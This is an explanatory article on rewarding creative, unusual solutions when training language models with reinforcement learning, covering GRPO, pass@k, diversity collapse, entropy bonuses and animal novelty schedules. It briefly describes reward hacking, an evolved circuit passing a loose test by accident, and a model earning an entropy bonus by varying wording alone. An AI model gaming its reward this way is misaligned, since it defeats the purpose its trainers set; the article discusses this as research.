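# Rewarding creative problem-solving in the training of general AI systems

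## What it means to reward creativity in training

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it to improve performance in mathematics, programming and science, where the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. Some researchers give extra reward to correct solutions that are also unusual. They hope this will produce systems that solve problems creatively, including problems that nobody thought to train them on. The results depend heavily on what earns the extra reward and when in training it applies.

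A student can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula, x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2, which gives 3 and 2. Or she can notice that 2 and 3 add up to 5 and multiply to 6, and write (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, which gives the same roots. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to distinguish differences of method from differences of wording. Factoring is a different strategy from using the formula, but two attempts with the formula follow the same strategy, even if one simplifies line by line and the other jumps to (5 ± 1)/2.

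Suppose a model nearly always uses the quadratic formula to solve quadratic equations, and its trainer wants to encourage factoring when it does occur. She needs a way to check that the answer is right and a way to judge whether the method is unusual, which requires choosing what to compare it with. She then needs a rule that turns both judgements into a numerical reward.

### New and valuable

Most psychologists who define creativity say that a creative product is both new and valuable in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) notes that this view is so common in psychology that it is called "the standard definition". Requiring both rules out a new but meaningless string of letters, as well as the thousandth correct use of the quadratic formula.

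Philosophers disagree about whether a creative thing must be valuable. A torture device can be ingenious, and denying that it is creative merely because it is bad seems forced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Paisley Livingston requires only that it be effective for its intended end. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value condition and focus on how the thing was produced. Trainers can't easily follow Hills and Bird, because they mostly score the product. For training, the workable definition of creativity is therefore producing something that is new relative to a stated reference set (the earlier solutions it is compared with) and valuable by a stated standard. The drawback is that a system can satisfy the stated standard while defeating the purpose behind it, a problem known as reward hacking.

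The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for psychological) from ideas that no one has had before (H-creative, for historical). Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Her examples from computing include both kinds. The BACON family of programs, begun in the 1970s, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. This was P-creative at best, since physicists had known those laws for centuries. Another early program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled practitioner.

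The distinction fits language models awkwardly. A model trained on a large share of the written record has been trained on many examples of factoring before its first training problem, so factoring is hardly new to it the way it is to a schoolchild. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) restates psychological novelty as difference from everything the system itself has generated, which at least gives something to measure against. Hu and colleagues compare an attempt only with the model's other attempts at the same problem in the same round of training. Factoring then counts as new if the other attempts all used the formula. This is much weaker than H-creativity, so the meaning of a claim that a training method "rewards creativity" depends on the reference set. Boden would not object to this modest target. She thinks P-creativity is the thing to explain, and she repeats Seymour Papert's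 warning against dismissing a machine because it can't match the greatest human achievements.

Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, an extract from her book *The Creative Mind*, also requires a creative idea to be surprising. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025) argue in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* that surprise and novelty are the same when a language model answers a particular request. The model is in effect a compressed version of its training data, so an answer it assigns low probability is both unexpected and unlike that data. This seems roughly right for a single request, which is why the two-part definition is enough.

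Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea arises:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an existing set of rules. Dickens piled up seven adjectives on Scrooge, which English grammar had always allowed.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

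Factoring a quadratic is exploratory, if it is creative at all, because the rules of algebra already permit it. Boden admits that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred, since even a slight change to the rules allows something that was impossible before.

In 2009 she judged that combination was the hardest of these for a machine, because it takes a vast store of knowledge to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. Language models have since acquired something like that store, so the order of difficulty may have changed. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark of combinational and exploratory problems, reports that larger models get better at recombination while their gains in exploration shrink. It suggests this is because exploration requires a model to leave the solution patterns that dominate its training data. This is only one benchmark, and the strongest model it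 tested, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer at the frontier. But if the finding holds, more data alone won't teach models to explore, which gives trainers a reason to try rewarding exploration.

### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. The model is called a *policy* when treated as a probability distribution over what to do next. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, from the first token to the final answer. In the usual reward setup, as Franceschelli and Musolesi describe it, every token counts as an action, the reward stays at zero until the text is complete, and the whole text then gets a single score.

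When a problem has a checkable answer, the score can come from a *verifier*, a program or procedure that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. It commonly returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for reaching correct answers and did not teach it to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. This matters for creativity because nobody prescribes the method, so the model can arrive at one that its trainers would not have demonstrated.

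A raw score of 1 says little until one knows how hard the problem was. Trainers therefore convert rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, the baseline comes from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The model produces a group of rollouts, the verifier scores each one, and

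advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a fixed reference model.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the quadratic. Two use the formula correctly, one factors correctly, and one goes wrong through a slip in arithmetic. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.25/0.43, or about +0.58, and the failed one gets about −1.73. Factoring earns exactly what the formula earns. Now let the trainer add a bonus of 0.5, an arbitrary figure, for any correct rollout whose method appears nowhere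 else in the group:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, worked line by line | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Formula, shortened | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Factoring | 1 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +1.15 |
| Formula with a slip | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |

The push toward factoring roughly doubles, and the push toward the formula falls by more than half, although the formula's reward has not changed. This happens because rewards in a group are relative, so a bonus for one solution lowers the relative reward of the others.

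Plain GRPO does favour one kind of rarity, a correct answer when most attempts fail. If only one of the four attempts succeeds, its advantage rises to +1.73, and if only one in sixteen succeeds, to +3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with reward, notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages on problems where nearly all the answers are wrong or nearly all are right. A lone success on a hard problem is therefore strongly reinforced, whatever its method. But the plain formula doesn't distinguish among several correct rollouts, and if all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

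*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates Boden's kinds of creativity in this vocabulary. Exploratory creativity means finding a new sequence of actions whose result is valuable enough. Transformational creativity means changing the policy, or the space of possibilities, in a way that makes new valuable results reachable. Under the looser of these definitions, an update that makes factoring available to a model that never used it would count as a small transformation. Boden's benzene example involves a much larger change, but the translation helps show what training adds. Reward changes the probabilities of what a model does, whereas sampling more from a fixed model can only explore what it already does with some probability.

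### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure of whether a model has kept several ways of solving problems is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.25, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. But p is usually unknown, and Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that putting an observed success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. They instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of k-sized subsets that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

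Pass@k becomes relevant to creativity when it is averaged over many problems. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per problem, the first model reaches 0.999, while the second stays at 0.5 because repeating a method that fails on a problem doesn't help. Hu and colleagues observe that ordinary reinforcement learning often pushes models toward the second pattern, an effect called diversity collapse. Pass@k is still indirect evidence of creativity, because lucky guesses also raise it and it doesn't show whether two successes used different methods.

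### The rule and the timetable

"Reward schedule" has two meanings, and work on creativity needs both. The first comes from behavioural psychology, where a schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. A pigeon may get food for every tenth peck, or after an unpredictable number of pecks, and the rule affects how fast and how persistently it pecks. A rule can also reward novelty, so that the animal gets food only for a response it has not made recently. The bonus for factoring is a schedule in this sense.

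In machine learning, a schedule more often means a timetable for changing some quantity during training. A trainer might hold the weight of the novelty bonus at 0.5 for the first thousand updates, so that the model tries many methods, and then lower it steadily to zero so that the model settles on what works. The rule for earning the bonus stays the same throughout.

A reward for being rare within the batch also fades as the rare method spreads, without anyone having planned it. If the bonus makes factoring popular, a later group may contain three solutions that factor and one that uses the formula, and the bonus then goes to the formula. A reward for differing from a fixed reference set, such as a library of published solutions, does not fade in this way, so a model could keep collecting it for the same trick indefinitely.

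### Rewarding what nobody has thought of

Much of this work aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI). The phrase "AGI-oriented training" has no settled technical meaning, but it is best understood as training meant to produce competence on problems that the designers did not foresee. The training problems, such as quadratics, are then a sample, and the trainer wants what the model learns from them to carry over to those unforeseen problems.

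A reward for creativity is hard to specify because its designer cannot describe in advance a solution that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that anyone who could foresee the result of a creative process at its beginning would not need the process. Similarly, a designer who listed the clever solutions that deserve a bonus would be listing solutions she already had. The reward therefore has to depend on a solution's effects.

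An answer to the equation is easy to check. Substituting 2 for x makes the left side 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, and this check works for any method, including one that no textbook contains. In other tasks, the desired effects are hard to describe. Boden gives the example of the artist Karl Sims, whose 1991 program bred images by random mutation, twelve at a time. Sims or a visitor picked the survivors by eye, because he did not know which visual properties a program should favour. Boden remarks that making the transformations is relatively easy, and that it is harder to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them.

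Even a precise test can be wrong. A verifier written by a chemist who believed that all organic molecules were open chains would have rejected Kekulé's ring structure for benzene. Tests tend to embody the assumptions of their time, and transformational ideas break such assumptions, so a reward may be least reliable for the most creative ideas.

A test can be too loose as well. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used an evolutionary algorithm to breed physical electronic circuits, selecting for those that oscillated. The algorithm produced a primitive radio receiver, which picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on the position of the monitor, the order in which the team had set some switches, and a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in on a workbench. No engineer would have proposed such a design, and a reward that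 prescribed how to build an oscillator would have excluded it. But the circuit passed the team's test even though it presumably would not have worked as an oscillator in another room.

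## Why ordinary reward narrows a model's solutions

Diversity collapse, the loss of alternative solutions during training, comes from how the training algorithm optimizes the reward. A plain right-or-wrong reward doesn't cause the collapse by itself, since it scores all correct methods the same.

### The same reward for any mix of methods

Suppose that a model, early in training, solves a quadratic correctly with the formula in 30% of its attempts, solves it correctly by factoring in 10%, and gets it wrong in the remaining 60%. Its expected reward is

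0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40.

A model that used each method 20% of the time would also score 0.40, and so would one that factored 40% of the time and never used the formula. The score depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers reaches the maximum expected reward of 1, whether it always gives the same solution or spreads its probability evenly over all the correct ones.

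The formula starts out three times as common as factoring, and training widens that gap instead of replacing wrong answers with both methods in the same proportion.

### Why the commoner method pulls ahead

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: an option with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^z. Training changes the logits. If we simplify and give each of the three outcomes a single logit, the slope of the expected reward with respect to an outcome's logit is

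probability of the outcome × (its reward − expected reward).

For the formula, this is 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.18. For factoring, it is 0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06, and for wrong answers, 0.60 × (0 − 0.40) = −0.24. Both correct methods beat the average reward by 0.60, but the formula's logit rises three times as far because the model already uses the formula three times as often. A step of size 1 multiplies the ratio of formula to factoring by e^(0.18 − 0.06), or about 1.13, raising it from 3.0 to about 3.4.

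Factoring still becomes more common at first, because both methods gain at the expense of wrong answers. Later it loses ground. Following the same slope in very small steps gives these figures:

| Stage of training | Formula | Factoring | Wrong | Ratio of formula to factoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| Wrong answers down to 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| Wrong answers down to 1% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 |

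Real training estimates the slope from a handful of rollouts, but the effect is the same. A group of ten would contain about three correct uses of the formula and one correct factoring. All four have the same advantage, so training reinforces the formula three times and factoring once.

Sampling also introduces chance. Even if two methods start out equally likely, a small group of samples will often contain more of one than the other, and the update then makes that method likelier to dominate the next group. Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy setting with a short list of outputs, three of them correct, where they could track every probability exactly. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, GRPO settled on one correct output arbitrarily. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, GRPO settled on that one.

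A method that becomes rare enough is missing from most samples. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups nothing reinforces it, and its probability falls further as rival methods gain. This makes recovery unlikely, though methods in a real network are not entirely separate. Solutions by formula and by factoring share a good deal of algebra, so practice at one may help the other. The toy results are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its speed.

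### How much narrowing researchers have found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with the models they started from, usually pretrained base models, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

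Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They also found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

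*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" and points to problems that the base model solves unreliably but would get with enough attempts. The model has little ability to lose on problems it never solved before training.

The decline doesn't appear in every comparison. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@16 from 33.3% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. On the easier AMC, the model's pass@16 fell from 90.0% to 87.5%, a difference of one problem in forty. A model twice the size improved on both. On very hard problems, 16 attempts may be too few to reveal the base model's wider range of solutions.

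Pass@k can miss a loss of methods. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) detects it using tasks in which the verifier also identifies which solution the model found, such as which valid colouring of a graph. The paper measures the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. In the quadratic example, this chance starts at 0.375 and drops to about 0.08 by the last row of the table. In the paper's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across tasks and training algorithms. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but afterwards it did so for as few as 22.

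Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a milder effect. They trained models for one pass through the data with six algorithms. The effective number of correct strategies fell with every algorithm whose result they could report, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of its starting value. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences among the algorithms mean little.

The strongest commercial models also repeat themselves. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, every answer was correct, but it averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. They had no earlier version of the model for comparison, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the repetition.

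### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

From the falling curves, Yue and colleagues drew the strong conclusion that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but gives it no fundamentally new ways to reason. The base model could also solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

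Later work supports part of this picture. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) inserted a small number of the trained model's token choices into its base model's output. This kept most of the gain in accuracy, and pass@256 was higher than in the fully trained model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the model's final output distribution but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Neither finding quite settles whether training adds abilities. If a solution depends on a few decisions that the base model would rarely make, learning to make them could reasonably count as gaining an ability.

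*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's range, but attributes this to the choice of training problems. When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most require a new approach. The paper argues that a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training material, can move the model beyond that range.

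Longer training may also help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work by Yao and colleagues for the claim that prolonged training can shift from exploiting common solutions to raising the probability of rare actions with high rewards. The three-outcome example has no such second phase, because factoring loses share throughout. But in the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell with more training, so duration alone can't decide the outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models* suggests that conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suited the task.

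The two sides also disagree about what it means to have an ability. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle produce any solution if it had unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct derivation, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is fair, but it makes the limit of a model's abilities depend on how many attempts are allowed. If training took a method from one attempt in a million to one in ten, anyone using the model would call it a new ability, even though a strict theorist could call it sharpening.

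### Too much practice on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation of falling pass@k that leaves room for new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts. If its true success rate is 1/8, then

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The model is already almost certain to solve this problem in 256 attempts. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating the model on whichever solution the model samples most. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

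One success in eight attempts is weak evidence that the success rate is 1/8. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will sometimes succeed in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on that problem is only about 92%. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty and still find that 97% of the expected marginal benefit to pass@256 lies in problems with no success in eight attempts.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went into problems from which it could learn almost nothing more. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

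They then repeated the training but updated the model only on problems it had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Using only problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks in the comparison. Using only problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the declines grew with the number of successes.

A model can learn from a group of attempts that all fail. Here the algorithm gave wrong attempts a negative weight, where GRPO would have given them zero. The update makes those attempts less likely and shifts the freed probability to all other possible attempts, right or wrong. *AGPO* (2026) warns that such training gives too little guidance when the model starts out weak or the space of possible solutions is vast.

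Chen and colleagues also built a less drastic method, Bayesian Boundary Gating. It gives most weight to problems with no successes, some to those with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares its pass@256 with that of the base model and of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that trains on every problem:

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
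| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the method mostly preserves what the base model could already do. The gain on AIME appears to go beyond that, but the test has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten points is three problems, and each figure comes from a single training run. The method also reduces the weight of correct rollouts, so not all of its advantage over REINFORCE comes from choosing different problems. It lowers single-attempt accuracy somewhat, with a pass@1 of 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 77.5% for GRPO.

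To test directly for new abilities, Chen and colleagues followed 265 problems from other benchmarks that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of standard RLVR, the model solved 70 of them at least once. But it solved 43 of these exactly once, and they calculated that an unchanged model would produce such a result half the time. It solved only three problems five times or more. By epoch 20, it could still solve 38 of the 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could.

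This weakens the argument of Yue and colleagues, because a fall in pass@256 is a net figure that can hide gains behind larger losses. The evidence for new abilities is still weak, because the problems with no success in eight attempts include many that the base model can already solve. Even on a problem with a pass@256 of 99%, the model fails all eight attempts about 87% of the time. Some of the benefit of training on those problems may therefore come from making rare successes more frequent, which Yue and colleagues would call sharpening. The evidence for losses is stronger, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

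### Why rewarding uncertainty is an unreliable fix

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for staying uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the available options, where p is the probability of each option. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds some multiple of the model's average next-token entropy to the training objective.

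The entropy bonus directly counteracts concentration, but it ignores correctness. In the middle row of the quadratic table, factoring and wrong answers each have a probability of 10%, so an entropy bonus on the three outcomes would support both equally. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes more generally that entropy can rise because a model spreads probability over invalid outputs. Yu and colleagues found that wrong rollouts had higher average token entropy than correct ones in all 12 comparisons, although in two the difference was within statistical uncertainty. Much of the entropy that a bonus would preserve may therefore come from wrong attempts.

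Token entropy also rises with variation in wording as well as method, so a model can collect the bonus by varying its synonyms. Suppose two models each write 200-token solutions. The first chooses between the formula and factoring with equal probability at one token, and that choice determines the rest of the solution. Its entropy averages 0.0035 per token. The second always uses the formula but chooses between "so" and "therefore" with equal probability in twenty places. Its entropy averages 0.07 per token, twenty times higher, although it uses only one method.

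Experiments with entropy bonuses have given mixed results. Across three models, Lochab and colleagues found that a bonus raised average pass@64 by between 0.2 and 2.1 points over plain GRPO. But correct solutions became more alike, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem fell from 0.182 to 0.154. In *DyJR* (2026), a bonus left average accuracy on six benchmarks almost unchanged, at 29.7% against 29.8% without it, though the experiment tried only one setting. In a small pilot in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), an entropy bonus and a novelty bonus both reached a peak pass@32 of 28.0%, but the run with the entropy bonus declined after the fifth training step, while the run with the novelty bonus stayed stable through step 20.

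The number of correct solutions a task has may explain some of the variation. According to *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, but hurt on a standard set of mathematics problems. A model that varies its attempts has a good chance of finding another correct answer when there are many, but mostly makes mistakes when there are few.

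Restoring entropy after training doesn't fully reverse the narrowing either. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature, which makes its token choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Very low entropy can still be a warning sign. One algorithm that Yu and colleagues tested drove entropy almost to zero. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, close to GRPO's 71.8%, but it kept the fewest correct strategies of any algorithm at that size and had the lowest pass@64. Yu and colleagues divide a model's uncertainty among three sources: failed attempts, different correct strategies, and different wordings of the same strategy. A trainer who wants creative solutions needs to protect the variety of correct strategies, which token entropy can't separate from the other two sources. To measure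 it, they had to group correct solutions by strategy and have people check the grouping.

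## Reward schedules for novelty in animals and people

Psychologists observed that reward can narrow behaviour long before anyone trained a language model. In 1951, Antonitis rewarded rats for poking their noses into a slot 50 centimetres long. Every position earned the same reward, but with practice the rats settled on one or a few places. When the reward stopped, their pokes spread out again.

Psychologists call it *extinction* when a response no longer brings a reward it used to bring. A rule that rewards only new behaviour always involves some extinction, because it stops rewarding whatever the animal has just done. Such rules make animals' behaviour more varied. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether the reward teaches the animal to vary its behaviour or the loss of reward drives it from one response to the next.

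### Two dolphins in Hawaii

In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, wanted to show audiences the first step in teaching an animal something. At each of four daily shows they chose a new behaviour, blew a whistle while the animal performed it, and then gave food. In *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, Pryor and Chase (2014) report that Malia, an adult rough-toothed dolphin, began to supply the new behaviour herself. First she swam fast, rolled onto her back, lifted her tail into the air and coasted across the tank. Over the next few weeks she leapt upside down, swam in a corkscrew, and turned over to draw long curves in the silt with her dorsal fin.

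The philosopher Gregory Bateson, a resident scientist at the institute next door, told the US Office of Naval Research about Malia. A research grant then paid for a deliberate repetition, which Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly published in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. They used Hou, a young female who had never taken part in an experiment. The trainer watched for a movement outside Hou's normal swimming, whistled during it, and then gave her a small fish. One observer watched from above the water and another through the glass wall of the tank. The team used headsets to record the observers' comments and the whistle on a single tape, then used the tape to chart each session in 15-second intervals.

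Grice (1948) found that an animal may learn little or nothing if its reward comes only half a second after the response, and a trainer can hardly deliver a fish that fast. The whistle solved this problem by marking the exact movement that earned the fish, whereas a language model that gets one score for a whole solution has no such marker.

The written rule counted any movement that was not part of normal swimming as novel. On its own, this rule would have let Hou earn fish for the same somersault indefinitely. The pressure for new behaviour came from the plan to reward, in each session, a type of response that no earlier session had rewarded. But Hou tended to swim in repetitive circles when she earned nothing, so the trainers sometimes had to depart from the plan and reward old behaviour to keep her responding.

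Early in training, the trainers stopped rewarding Hou for porpoising, a smooth leap out of the water and back in. She began to leap in front of the trainer, enter the water upside down, right herself, swim in a large circle and return to leap again. She did this 25 times in twelve and a half minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet. The trainers then rewarded the new pattern.

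On the 16th day, Hou's behaviour changed abruptly. She became very active as soon as the trainer appeared, and she somersaulted around her long axis in mid-air 44 times. She mixed these flips with some previously rewarded responses and three more new ones: an upside-down tail slap, a sideways swipe of the tail, and an aerial spin around her short axis. Pryor and Chase compare the burst to how animals learn a difficult discrimination, performing at chance for some time and then improving quickly.

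Training ended after a little over thirty sessions because Hou's behaviour had become so complex that the trainers had difficulty telling her movements apart and describing them. She was still producing new movements, but the observers could no longer reliably judge which ones were new, as a reward for novelty requires.

Hou's inventions were new mainly compared with her own past behaviour, because they stayed within the normal range of her species. Malia did things that the trainers had never seen in a dolphin of any species. Both dolphins also kept behaving unusually outside the sessions. Malia once jumped out of the water, skidded across six feet of wet pavement, and tapped a trainer on the ankle with her snout.

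Behaviour analysts have often cited the 1969 study as proof that a trainer can reward novelty itself. *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* (Holth, 2012) re-examines the original report and calls that conclusion questionable. Holth's commentary *Variability as an Operant?* (2012) adds that when reward and extinction alternate, new behaviour typically appears during extinction. Hou's upside-down leaps fit this well, since they developed while she was earning nothing and the fish came afterwards. The burst on the 16th day fits less easily, because four new types of response appeared in one session. But the planned experiment had only one dolphin, and no comparison animal received fish regardless of what it did, so the study can't show whether the new behaviour came from rewarding novelty or from withholding reward.

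### Schedules that a computer can apply

Laboratory researchers turned to much simpler behaviour to avoid relying on an observer's judgement. A pigeon faces a left key (L) and a right key (R) and pecks a fixed number of times. A computer records the sequence, such as LLRR, and delivers either food or a short timeout. Four pecks allow 2⁴ = 16 sequences, and eight allow 256.

Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, describe three kinds of rule that researchers have used to demand variety:

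- A *lag n* schedule pays for a sequence that differs from each of the last n sequences.
- A *frequency-dependent* schedule pays for the sequence that the bird has used least, or pays with a higher probability the less often the bird has used it.
- A *threshold* schedule pays for any sequence whose share of trials is at or below a set limit.

Take a pigeon that pecks only twice per trial, and suppose its last ten trials were LL, LL, RL, LL, RR, LL, LL, LR, RR and LR. The rules disagree about what should earn food next:

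| Next sequence | Share of last ten trials | Lag 2 | Rarest only | Threshold of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 50% | Food | No food | No food |
| LR | 20% | No food | No food | Food |
| RL | 10% | Food | Food | Food |
| RR | 20% | No food | No food | Food |

The lag schedule rewards LL, the bird's most common sequence, because LL does not appear in the last two trials. The threshold schedule rewards LR even though the bird has just done it. Denney and Neuringer used a threshold of 9% with four-peck sequences. A bird that used all 16 sequences equally often would use each one 6.25% of the time, so a sequence could be somewhat more frequent than that and still be rewarded.

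An animal can meet a demand for variety without being unpredictable. A pigeon can earn food on every trial under lag 2 by rotating through three sequences in a fixed order, and Holth notes that Machado's pigeons did this. In another of Machado's experiments, where pecking the less-used key was more likely to produce food, the birds alternated left and right. If the required rotation is too long for the bird to track, it can't use this strategy, and its pecking starts to look random.

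For a bird that does peck at random, the difficulty of a lag schedule is easy to calculate. With N equally likely sequences, the chance of meeting the requirement is

(1 − 1/N)^n.

Under a lag 5 rule, a sequence of pecks earns food only if it differs from each of the previous five. A pigeon pecking two keys at random would meet this rule about 72% of the time with four-peck sequences and 98% of the time with eight-peck sequences, because longer sequences can vary in more ways. When Page and Neuringer lengthened the sequence from four to six and then eight pecks, their pigeons earned food more often, although the variation within the sequences hardly changed.

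Under all of these rules, an animal that varies more usually also gets more food, so it is hard to tell which change affects its behaviour. Machado's *percentile* schedule separates the two. In a simplified version, the computer scores each sequence for how unusual it is and compares the score with those of the bird's last nine sequences. Suppose the bird gets food whenever a sequence beats at least seven of the nine. If its behaviour is stable and scores rarely tie, about 30% of trials will end in food, however varied or repetitive the bird is. The experimenter could instead accept sequences that beat at least four of the nine, which is about 60% of them, and give food for a random half of those. The bird then gets the same amount of food but doesn't have to vary as much.

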